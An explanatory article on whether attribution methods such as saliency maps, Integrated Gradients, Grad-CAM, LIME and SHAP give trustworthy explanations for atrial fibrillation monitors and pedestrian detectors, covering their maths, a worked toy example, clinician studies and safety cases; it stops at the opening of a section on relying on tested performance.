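# Can explanations from neural networks be trusted in health monitors and self-driving perception?

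## What the monitors do and how their explanations are computed

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. They score each part of the input (a pixel in a photograph, a sample in a heart recording, a measurement such as age) by how much it contributed to that output. When the input is an image or a signal, software usually draws the scores over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Nearly all of these methods produce post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure generates them after the network has been trained for accuracy without being made readable.

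Such procedures are in demand because the networks are large and abstract. A modern network turns its input into an output using millions of learned numbers, hardly any of which mean much to a reader on their own, and it leaves no chain of reasoning that a person could follow. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier AI systems worked through explicit symbols and tended to leave such a chain.

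That matters most where somebody has to act on an output or answer for it later. People who build, study and regulate such systems disagree about what to do. Some want explanations to accompany safety-relevant outputs, some prefer to rely on tested performance, and others argue for models that people can read directly. Two examples make the disagreement easier to follow. One is a wrist or patch monitor that flags an abnormal heart rhythm, and the other is a camera network in a car that detects pedestrians.

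### The heart monitor

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a heart condition that makes the heartbeat irregular and often fast. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) puts the number of people with AF in 2019 at 59 million. AF raises the risk of stroke about fivefold, according to *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (2025), and anticoagulant drugs can greatly reduce that risk. Many patients never get the drugs because their episodes cause no symptoms or stop before anyone takes a recording. This is why a device that people wear all day is appealing.

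One signal such a device can use is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a record of the heart's electrical activity taken from electrodes on the skin. In a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave appears when the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. A tall spike, the R wave, follows as the lower chambers activate. During AF the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P wave vanishes or shrinks and the spacing between R waves (the R-R interval) becomes irregular. Cardiologists look for these signs, and *Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Machine Learning* (2026) lists the same two, irregular R-R intervals and missing organized atrial activity, as the key indicators.

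For continuous monitoring, most watches use a photoplethysmogram (PPG), or pulse signal, instead of an ECG. A small light and a light detector on the skin measure changes in blood volume with each heartbeat. The pulse signal shows the heart's rhythm but has no P wave, because it measures blood arriving at the wrist rather than the electrical event that started the beat. A heatmap over a pulse signal can therefore highlight only the timing and shape of pulses, whereas a heatmap over an ECG can highlight where a P wave should be.

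*Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* describes the traditional way to find AF in a pulse signal, in which software picks out individual pulse waves, measures the intervals between them, and computes how much those intervals vary. An engineer who doubts an alarm can check these steps, for example by printing the list of intervals. A deep learning model computes a probability directly from the signal, without producing such a list. Attribution is an attempt to restore some of the lost ability to check how the software reached its result.

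The monitor classifies AF as present or absent, and the wearer receives either a notification or nothing. Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature uses an app on the watch and another on the phone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *De Novo Summary (DEN180042)* describes its notifications as potential findings that a medical professional should review before anyone makes a clinical decision. Fitbit's equivalent collects data only while the user is still, and *Fitbit Irregular Rhythm Notifications*, an entry in the public medical device database AccessGUDID, warns that a user who gets no notification may still have disease.

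People who use the Apple feature usually have no known heart problem; the FDA text that Innolitics reproduces excludes anyone already diagnosed with AF. According to Innolitics, version 2.0 of the feature provides, along with the alert, a history of past notifications and the times of the irregular tachograms (plots of the gaps between successive beats) behind each one. This list of times is a modest explanation, since it identifies the readings that triggered the alert but does not score the parts of a reading.

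Attribution scores are more likely to reach a clinician, at an appointment some days after the alert or while reading a batch of recordings from a patch. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents software for this kind of reader. The paper's AF model takes ten seconds of ECG from twelve leads (electrical views of the heart) at 250 samples a second, or 30,000 numbers in all, and returns class probabilities. The software then draws attributions from six methods as strips of colour under the waveform, lined up with it in time. It can also pool the scores into bins, and a bin of 25 samples covers a tenth of a second, roughly the length of a P wave. Twelve-lead recordings are made in a clinic, and a watch or patch records fewer leads, but the input and output have the same form.

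Jang and Jo note that clinicians prefer results in the familiar ECG layout and find other formats harder to act on. Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* that a lay user needs something simple, while a medical professional needs more detail about what drove the result. Their review covers 25 papers on wearables, in which post hoc methods predominate. Outside cardiology, one group applied Grad-CAM to skin conductance to study pain, and another applied LIME to motion data to study falls (both methods appear below).

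### The pedestrian detector

A camera network takes one frame at a time, a grid of pixels with three colour values each. It returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. If a box's "pedestrian" score exceeds a threshold, the box goes to the planning software, which may slow or stop the car.

An attribution method explains a single number, but a detector produces many, so the engineer has to choose one, such as the pedestrian score of one box. The heatmap then shows how the pixels of the frame contributed to that score. The choice is harder when the network misses a pedestrian, because it has reported no box. The engineer has to search the candidate boxes that fell below the threshold, find one where the person stood, and explain its low score. People probably care about this case most, and it requires the most judgement about what to explain.

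The people who might receive these explanations have very different amounts of time to use them. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that a driver in a level 3 vehicle may do something else while the car drives, but must be ready to take over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A driver with a few seconds to grab the wheel can use a short warning but can do very little with a heatmap. In level 4 and 5 vehicles, no driver has to stay alert, so an explanation inside the car would go to a passenger.

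Safety engineers have weeks or months to examine the detector before release and again after every change, looking for patterns in its errors. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite research by Li and others that found detectors prone to miss pedestrians who are children or have darker skin. A table of miss rates is enough to reveal such a gap, and an engineer might then draw heatmaps for the missed people to look for a cause. Regulators get involved when they audit or certify the vehicle. After a crash, an accident investigator works from stored frames to establish what the system responded to and who is liable. The investigator also needs the exact version of the network that was running at the time, since a later version may have different attributions for the same frame.

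### Scores that come from gradients

Write $f$ for the network, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the one number to explain. The simplest method takes the gradient of $f$, the list of slopes that give how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrive at it by way of a linear model. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be a fair measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to the given image a linear approximation holds, and its weights are the partial derivatives:

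$$w_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency map shows the absolute value $|w_i|$ at each pixel. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three channels' absolute values at each pixel. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the output a lot. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map does not show whether a pixel pushes the pedestrian score up or down.

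These scores take little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, produces all $n$ scores in a single backward pass, or 30,000 for a ten-second ECG. It requires a copy of the network that software can differentiate. A popular variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients, which gives a less speckled picture. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses SmoothGrad on traffic-sign classifiers, alongside the plain gradient and the method described next.

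Gradients miss a feature's effect wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input, $x$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of zero, although only $x$ could have moved the output from 0 to 1. To rule this out, they propose a requirement called sensitivity: if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

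Their own method, Integrated Gradients, meets the requirement by collecting slopes along a path. The user first chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, computes the gradient at each point on the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

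$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

No computer evaluates the integral exactly for a large network. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes out the finite version that people run in practice, with $m$ evenly spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

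Sundararajan and colleagues say that computing the scores takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. If the AF probability is 0.9 for the patient's recording and 0.1 for the baseline, the scores over all samples sum to 0.8. The method also satisfies what they call implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input always get the same scores, however different they are inside.

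The scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), whose DeepLIFT method also uses a reference input, suggests that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a camera, the usual answer is a black frame. A pixel that is already black then has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets a score of zero no matter how the network uses it, even if it belongs to a pedestrian wearing black. A neutral input is harder to define for an ECG. A flat line is the obvious counterpart of a black image, but a monitor also records a flat line when an electrode falls off. A normal heartbeat is another candidate, and it leads to different scores.

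Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on an inner layer of the network instead of the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across an image. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid that holds how strongly the filter responded at each location. The last convolutional layer is the usual choice, because its filters respond to fairly meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its grid still preserves where they were. Let $A^k$ be the feature map of filter $k$, with $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM computes the slope of the score with respect to every cell, averages those slopes into one weight per filter, and adds up the feature maps with these weights:

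$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only the evidence for the class. Software then stretches the small grid over the full image. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. A distant pedestrian might fit into two or three cells. On an ECG, the grid becomes a single row along the time axis, and its resolution depends on the layer. The method is fast, but it needs gradients and the activations of an inner layer. The score $f$ can be any differentiable number in the network, such as the score for one box in a pedestrian detector.

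### Scores that need only outputs

The remaining two methods change the input, run the network again and record how its output changes, without examining the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a model simple enough to read.

It begins by cutting the input into pieces that a person would recognize. For an image these are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and for an ECG they could be single beats or stretches of a fixed length. A row of ones and zeros $z'$ then records which pieces are present. LIME generates many versions $z$ of the input with a random selection of pieces greyed out, and obtains the network's output $f(z)$ for each. It gives every version a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, and finally fits a linear model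 $g$ to the outputs by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, which in practice limits the explanation to a few pieces. The coefficients of $g$ for those pieces are the attribution. The width $\sigma$ sets how far "near" extends.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the purpose of an explanation with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the reasoning. The method needs a lot of computation because it reruns the network hundreds or thousands of times. They reported about ten minutes per explanation for a large image network. Hardware has improved a great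 deal since then, but the method is still poorly suited to a device that runs on a coin-sized battery.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Suppose that the features are revealed to the model one after another, and that each gets credit for the change in the output when its turn comes. The credit depends on who went before, so the rule averages over all possible orders. With $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

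$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores plus the average output add up to the model's output. Second, an absent feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not go down. None of these properties concerns whether a reader will draw the right conclusion from the scores.

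The Shapley formula is hard to apply to a heart monitor for two reasons. First, the number of subsets doubles with each feature, so ten segments of an ECG give 1,024 subsets and thirty give over a billion. Kernel SHAP avoids the full count by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit recovers the Shapley values. Second, a network cannot run with some of its input missing. The usual remedy is to fill the gaps with values from other recordings, which assumes that features are independent of one another and can produce patchwork heartbeats that no patient would have.

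An investigator who has only a sealed copy of the network can use LIME or Kernel SHAP, but the gradient methods require the weights or the manufacturer's cooperation. Engineers often shrink a network before installing it on a small device, either by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization) or by removing weights (pruning). The software that runs the shrunken copy typically computes outputs but not gradients, so an investigator may have to compute gradients from the original network, which is, strictly speaking, a different model from the one on the device.

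### One small model, several attributions

A model with two inputs is enough to show how far these methods can diverge. Let $x_1$ be the irregularity of the rhythm and $x_2$ the degree to which the P wave is missing, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the AF score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Either sign at full strength brings the score to its maximum, so adding the second doesn't raise it further. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behaviour to explain saturation. The medical labels are only for illustration, since a real network would receive raw voltages. The patient shows both signs fully, so the input is $(1, 1)$ and the score is 1. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, a regular rhythm with normal P waves, where the score is 0.

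At $(1, 1)$ the inputs sum to 2, well past the point where the function levels off, so both slopes are zero and the plain gradient is $(0, 0)$. Removing one sign at a time also gives $(0, 0)$, because the score stays at 1 without the irregular rhythm ($f(0, 1) = 1$) and without the missing P wave ($f(1, 0) = 1$).

Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the function is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to each sign is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the attribution is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A finite sum only approximates this, giving 0.4 for each sign with five steps and 0.49 with 51.

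The Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the irregular rhythm is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the missing P wave then adds 0. In the other order, the missing P wave adds 1 and the irregular rhythm adds 0. The averages are again $(0.5, 0.5)$.

LIME's coefficients depend on its settings. If it scores all four on-off combinations of the signs once, measures straight-line distance and applies no complexity penalty, the coefficient for each sign is $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$. This is about 0.27 when $\sigma = 1$ and approaches 0.5 as $\sigma$ grows. It falls towards zero as $\sigma$ shrinks, because the fit then concentrates on the combinations closest to the patient's, where the function is flat. Grad-CAM cannot be applied because this model has no convolutional layer.

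None of these calculations contains a mistake. They are correct answers to different questions about the same model.

| Method | Attribution at (1, 1) | Question that the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | Would a slightly weaker sign change the score? |
| Removing one sign | (0, 0) | Would the score fall if this sign were absent and the other stayed? |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | As both signs grow together from the baseline, how much of the rise comes through each? |
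| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does each sign add, averaged over the orders in which one can introduce them? |
| LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | (0.27, 0.27) | Which linear model best fits the score when signs are switched on and off, with cases near the patient counting most? |

This model's alarm would have been just as strong with either sign alone, but a cardiologist who sees 0.5 and 0.5 could easily conclude that each sign supplied half of the evidence and that the alarm would have been weaker with only one. That reading would be correct for a different model, $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which has exactly the same Integrated Gradients and Shapley values at this input. The removal test distinguishes the two models, giving two zeros for the first and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, but a reader who sees two zeros may conclude that the model ignored both signs.

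Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley values split it evenly. They call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the regular heartbeat in the AF example is replaced with a reference from a patient whose rhythm is regular but whose P wave is missing, at $(0, 1)$, the baseline score is already 1. There is then no difference to divide between the inputs, so both methods return $(0, 0)$.

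### Terms for judging an explanation

Several attributions can be correct at once, so researchers need criteria for judging them. One is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Suwal and colleagues consider it the most crucial of their quantitative measures. Researchers usually test it by deleting the features the explanation scores highly and checking whether the model's performance drops. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a limited form called local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, but not elsewhere.

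Plausibility is how far an explanation looks right to a human expert. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. A heatmap centred on the P wave will look right to a cardiologist even if the network responded to interference from a loose electrode. A faithful heatmap of the same network would highlight the interference and look like a malfunction of the explanation software.

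Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes in ways that should not matter. For example, two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart by the same camera show nearly the same pedestrian, so their heatmaps should also be nearly the same. If the network gives a different answer for the second frame, the explanation should change too.

Engineers in safety-critical industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that the car is acceptably safe on certain roads in daylight, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. One claim might be that the detector misses fewer than a stated share of pedestrians, which test results can support directly. Another might be that the detector responds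 to the person and not to the painted crossing underneath, so that it will also work where there is no crossing. A safety engineer might offer heatmaps to support this second claim. To count as evidence, the heatmaps would have to be faithful, not just look right to a reviewer, and stable enough that a handful of frames can represent the rest.

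## The case for requiring explanations

People who want explanations to accompany safety-relevant outputs are usually thinking of either a clinician who has to decide what to do about one patient or an engineer who has to persuade a reviewer that a system will behave acceptably in many situations nobody has tested. These needs lead to separate arguments, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

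### Answering for one patient

The clinical argument is that a person remains responsible for what happens after software raises an alarm. If a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant because a monitor reported AF, and the patient later has a serious bleed, the doctor may have to justify the prescription to the patient, to colleagues or to a court. Citing the alert is unlikely to satisfy any of them. Supporters of explanations conclude that, before acting, the doctor needs reasons she can check against everything else she knows about the patient.

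Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not suspected was at risk of it. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high risk. Both groups saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had produced the output so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. One junior clinician said that they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than a number they understood.

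Attribution scores meet that request fairly directly, but the clinicians also asked for things that no attribution method provides. They wanted to know what information the model lacked about a patient, and they wanted a certainty score with each prediction. Some suggested that the software should stay silent unless it was very certain, because they worried about alarm fatigue. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. All ten also said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly turned out to be right about their own patients. The sample was small, the participants already knew about machine learning tools, and the tools in the scenarios were hypothetical. The interviews are decent evidence of what clinicians ask for, but very weak evidence that getting it would improve their decisions.

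Other interviews suggest that the need for explanations varies a lot between decisions. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse says that a suggestion about which bed to move a patient to needs little explanation, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia, which a doctor might confuse with chronic lung disease. Another nurse thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) mainly wanted help evaluating plans they already had in mind. When a guideline settled the decision, they valued AI only if it reinforced the guideline. They saw more promise in unusual cases, but doubted that the software could account for the full complexity of those patients.

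The need for an explanation also depends on what other tests are available. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that a clinician in a well-resourced hospital can compare an AI output with further tests or a specialist's opinion, whereas a clinician in a poorer setting often has neither and depends more on the explanation. Even a quick, cheap test like an ECG may not settle whether an AF alert was correct. AF often comes and goes, so a normal ECG a week later does not refute the alert, and the doctor has to rely on the alert and whatever the device stored with it.

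If the device stored the ECG itself, a heatmap could direct her to a few seconds out of many hours to check for missing P waves. She relies on her own reading of the signal, so the heatmap only has to point her to a useful place. It is less helpful when the highlighted beats look normal, because she cannot tell whether the alert was false or the heatmap highlighted the wrong beats.

### An alert that people ignored

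*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes software at an emergency call centre in Copenhagen that analyses calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest, without explaining why. Cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of calls, and dispatchers recognize about 75% of them. Each minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival.

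On recordings of past calls, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so sooner. A randomized trial confirmed its performance. Yet dispatchers who saw its alerts rarely acted adequately on them, so they did not recognize cardiac arrest significantly better than dispatchers who saw no alerts.

Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers did not trust the software, which raised many false alarms and did not show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or how confident it was. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert had no information to help her decide whether to follow it. They call this an "epistemic gap", and even argue that a system with such a gap does not support decisions at all, even if its makers say it does. They suggest highlighting the words that counted most towards the alert, perhaps with LIME. A dispatcher might then notice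 that a phrase she had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the alert was based on something irrelevant.

The case shows that good software can fail to help when people do not trust it. But it is unclear whether explanations would have fixed the problem, because nobody ran the trial with them, and the false alarms alone might account for the result. Amann and colleagues also concede that patients might do better if the dispatchers had no part in the decision. This complicates the case for explanations, because an explanation that helps a dispatcher overrule a false alarm could also lead her to dismiss a correct one. Amann and colleagues see no valid argument against including explanations that are sound, validated and easy to understand, but they doubt that developers can readily produce these for neural networks, and they oppose any law that would require explanations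 in every case.

### Checking a system that has no specification

The engineering argument for explanations applies even if no clinician or driver ever sees one. In conventional safety engineering, someone writes down what the software must do, and others check that it does. A requirement for a braking controller might specify how quickly the pressure must rise after a command, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers supply labelled examples instead, so a reviewer has no requirement to trace through the trained network.

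*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can help validate medical software. Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its intended use. Without a full specification, developers have little to verify the system against. They often use human performance as the standard instead, but clinicians disagree with one another, and the same clinician's performance changes over time. With explanations, developers can validate a system more directly by showing experts the factors behind its predictions and asking whether those factors make medical sense.

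Explanations matter because a network can reach the right answers through a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the available data but not elsewhere. Test data from the same source contain the same cue, so the test score stays high. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier they had trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out test posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

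The attribution proved nothing by itself, but it was useful here because it gave the researchers a suspicion they could check by counting words in the training data. An attribution method used this way doesn't have to be right every time, because a separate check will expose a false lead. This is probably the most secure part of the case for explanations. It is much less secure to conclude that there is no shortcut because a batch of explanations shows nothing odd, since the method may have missed one.

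Words are also unusually easy to judge as explanations. Anyone can see that "Posting" is a bad reason to classify a message as atheist, but a highlighted patch at a pedestrian's feet could mean that the detector responds to the shoes, the shadow or the painted crossing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted regions of an image may not correspond to concepts that are meaningful to people. For images, they suggest methods that measure how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as one defined by clinicians.

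### Where explanations enter a safety case

Jia and colleagues work through a full example in which their network predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can force staff to reinsert it urgently, and leaving it in too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

The developers first had to consider explainability when they chose a type of model. They compared six by area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The convolutional network scored 0.923, while logistic regression, which people can read directly, scored 0.827. They chose the network and accepted that it would need post hoc explanations. Their own rule would have favoured the readable model if the scores had been similar.

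During training, the team had to decide whether to include patients whose tube had to go back in within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training example had helped or harmed the prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had gone back in. In a wider look at that group, the team found more harmful examples than helpful ones, so they excluded all of it. Influence functions score training examples, so the team was debugging with an explanation but not with an attribution.

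To validate the model, the team computed DeepLIFT attribution scores and averaged them over the whole dataset. Level of sedation scored highest, followed by the oxygen fraction in the inhaled air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, while ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed well with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with the opinions of clinicians. The team also generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's record that reverse the prediction. For one patient, at least five measurements had to change, which suggests that no single measurement determined the prediction, though the team notes that one patient is too few to establish robustness.

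These results are then used in a safety case. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement of predicting readiness in good time. A lower-level claim is that the model has learned a valid clinical association. This rests on two narrower claims, that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice of method and that clinical evidence supports the ranking it produced.

Neither of the narrower claims establishes that the scores are faithful to this network. DeepLIFT was chosen because it copes with abrupt changes in the gradient and with saturation, but a method with those strengths can still misdescribe a particular model. Agreement with the checklist shows only that the ranking is plausible. The reference input is also strange because it combines the lowest value of every feature in the dataset, and such a patient probably never existed. Finally, a near-zero average score for ethnicity over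 the whole dataset could hide a large effect on a small group.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and they cite two studies with different conclusions about plain gradients. They also require developers to generate new explanations whenever the model changes. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety on their own, and that a system like theirs would often need clinical trials as well.

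The case for driving has a similar structure. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the published work into five roles for explanation:

- Interpretable design, which makes a component readable from the start.
- Interpretable surrogate models, which are readable models that imitate an opaque one.
- Interpretable monitoring, which checks a component while the car is running.
- Auxiliary explanations, which accompany an output with extra information.
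- Interpretable validation, which examines the system before release.

A heatmap over one detected pedestrian is best classed as an auxiliary explanation. Engineers who collect thousands of heatmaps before release and look for patterns in them are doing validation.

Engineers can use the same tools to investigate failures. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report on software that controls physical machines, Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) write that engineers need to know what caused a failure and how to reproduce it. A heatmap for a missed pedestrian might suggest that glare beside the person lowered the detector's score. An engineer can test this by removing the glare from the stored frame and running the detector again, much as Ribeiro and colleagues could check an explanation by counting header words.

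Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that explainable AI is an "essential tool" for safe and trustworthy driving systems. They argue mostly from general requirements for transparency and accountability, including those in ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group. Amann and colleagues interpret the same guidelines as treating explainability as useful but not necessary, provided that developers achieve transparency in other ways, such as detailed documentation of data and algorithms. Even if regulators need transparency, it therefore takes a separate argument to show that they need explanations of individual outputs.

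### What both arguments assume

Both arguments combine a view about what people are owed, or what counts as adequate evidence, with claims that somebody could test.

| Premise | Clinical argument | Engineering argument | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Whoever answers for a decision needs grounds beyond the software's track record | Test scores cannot fully replace a missing specification | Mainly a value judgement for the clinician, partly empirical for the engineer |
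| Faithfulness | The scores show what led to this alert | The scores show which cues the network relies on | Empirical |
| Stability | Nearly identical recordings of one patient yield the same grounds | The explanations that engineers inspect can represent the rest | Empirical |
| Good use | Clinicians act on more of the correct alerts and fewer of the wrong ones | Engineers notice a wrong cue and correct it | Empirical |

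The first premises are fairly well supported. The newsgroup classifier shows that a model can score well on a test for bad reasons, and the interviews show that clinicians want reasons for a model's output. Philosophers and doctors still argue about whether clinicians need them. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* discusses whether accuracy alone could justify responsible use. The other three premises, that explanations are faithful, stable and used well, have much less support in this literature. Interviews cannot establish that a heatmap is faithful, and a safety argument that assumes stability does not test it. Whether people use explanations well has to be tested in trials with clinicians and engineers.

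Faithfulness is important because a plausible explanation can change a doctor's mind. A senior doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* says, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". That is sensible if plausible explanations are usually faithful. Otherwise, the doctor will sometimes abandon a correct judgement because of an explanation that has little to do with how the software reached its output.

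### One decision or a whole system

An explanation that justifies one decision may be useless as support for a claim about the whole system, and vice versa. Under the definition from Greenyer and colleagues' seminar, something explains a thing to a group of people only if it makes a representative member of that group understand that thing. In their example, a navigation system leads a driver off a motorway and straight back on. The full log of traffic messages would explain the detour to an engineer, but the driver needs an accident symbol on the map.

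Regulators and clinicians want different things explained. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops that the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, held with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The group examined three models that predict heart attack risk, built on records of 10,000 synthetic patients. The regulators wanted global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all patients, and showed little interest in why it had reached a particular decision. The clinicians wanted only a short briefing on the model as a whole. They found local explanations, which concern one patient, useful for deciding whether to trust an output, although LIME's charts were slow to read.

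A global ranking of features can raise questions that an explanation of one patient's prediction would not. Living in the North East of England was among the five most important features in the logistic regression model, but the other two models had no region in their top five. A regulator might reasonably ask what region is a proxy for, and whether it would still be predictive in a hospital elsewhere. The regulators in the workshops saw such differences as a reason to compare several models before approving one.

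For one patient in the workshops, an explanation served one of the two purposes but not the other. The neural network was 97% confident that this patient was at high risk, and it was wrong. LIME attributed the prediction to an age over 75, a history of AF, kidney disease and stroke, and a weight above 91.8 kg, which the group considered clinically valid reasons. Assuming the explanation was faithful, it supported the claim that the network relies on sensible factors, but nothing in it hinted that this prediction was wrong.

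An explanation that accounts well for a single case can mislead people who treat it as evidence about all cases. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on the painted crossing in 1% of frames. An engineer who inspects heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen frames has about a 61% chance of seeing none of those frames, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. She would need to inspect about 300 frames for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Both figures assume that every heatmap is faithful and that she recognizes the problem when she sees it.

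## The case for relying on tested performance instead

An engineer with 300 labelled frames can run a pedestrian detector on them and count the people it misses, without producing or interpreting a heatmap. Some researchers think such measurements should determine whether a system is used, and that explanations in their current state should not be a condition of approval.

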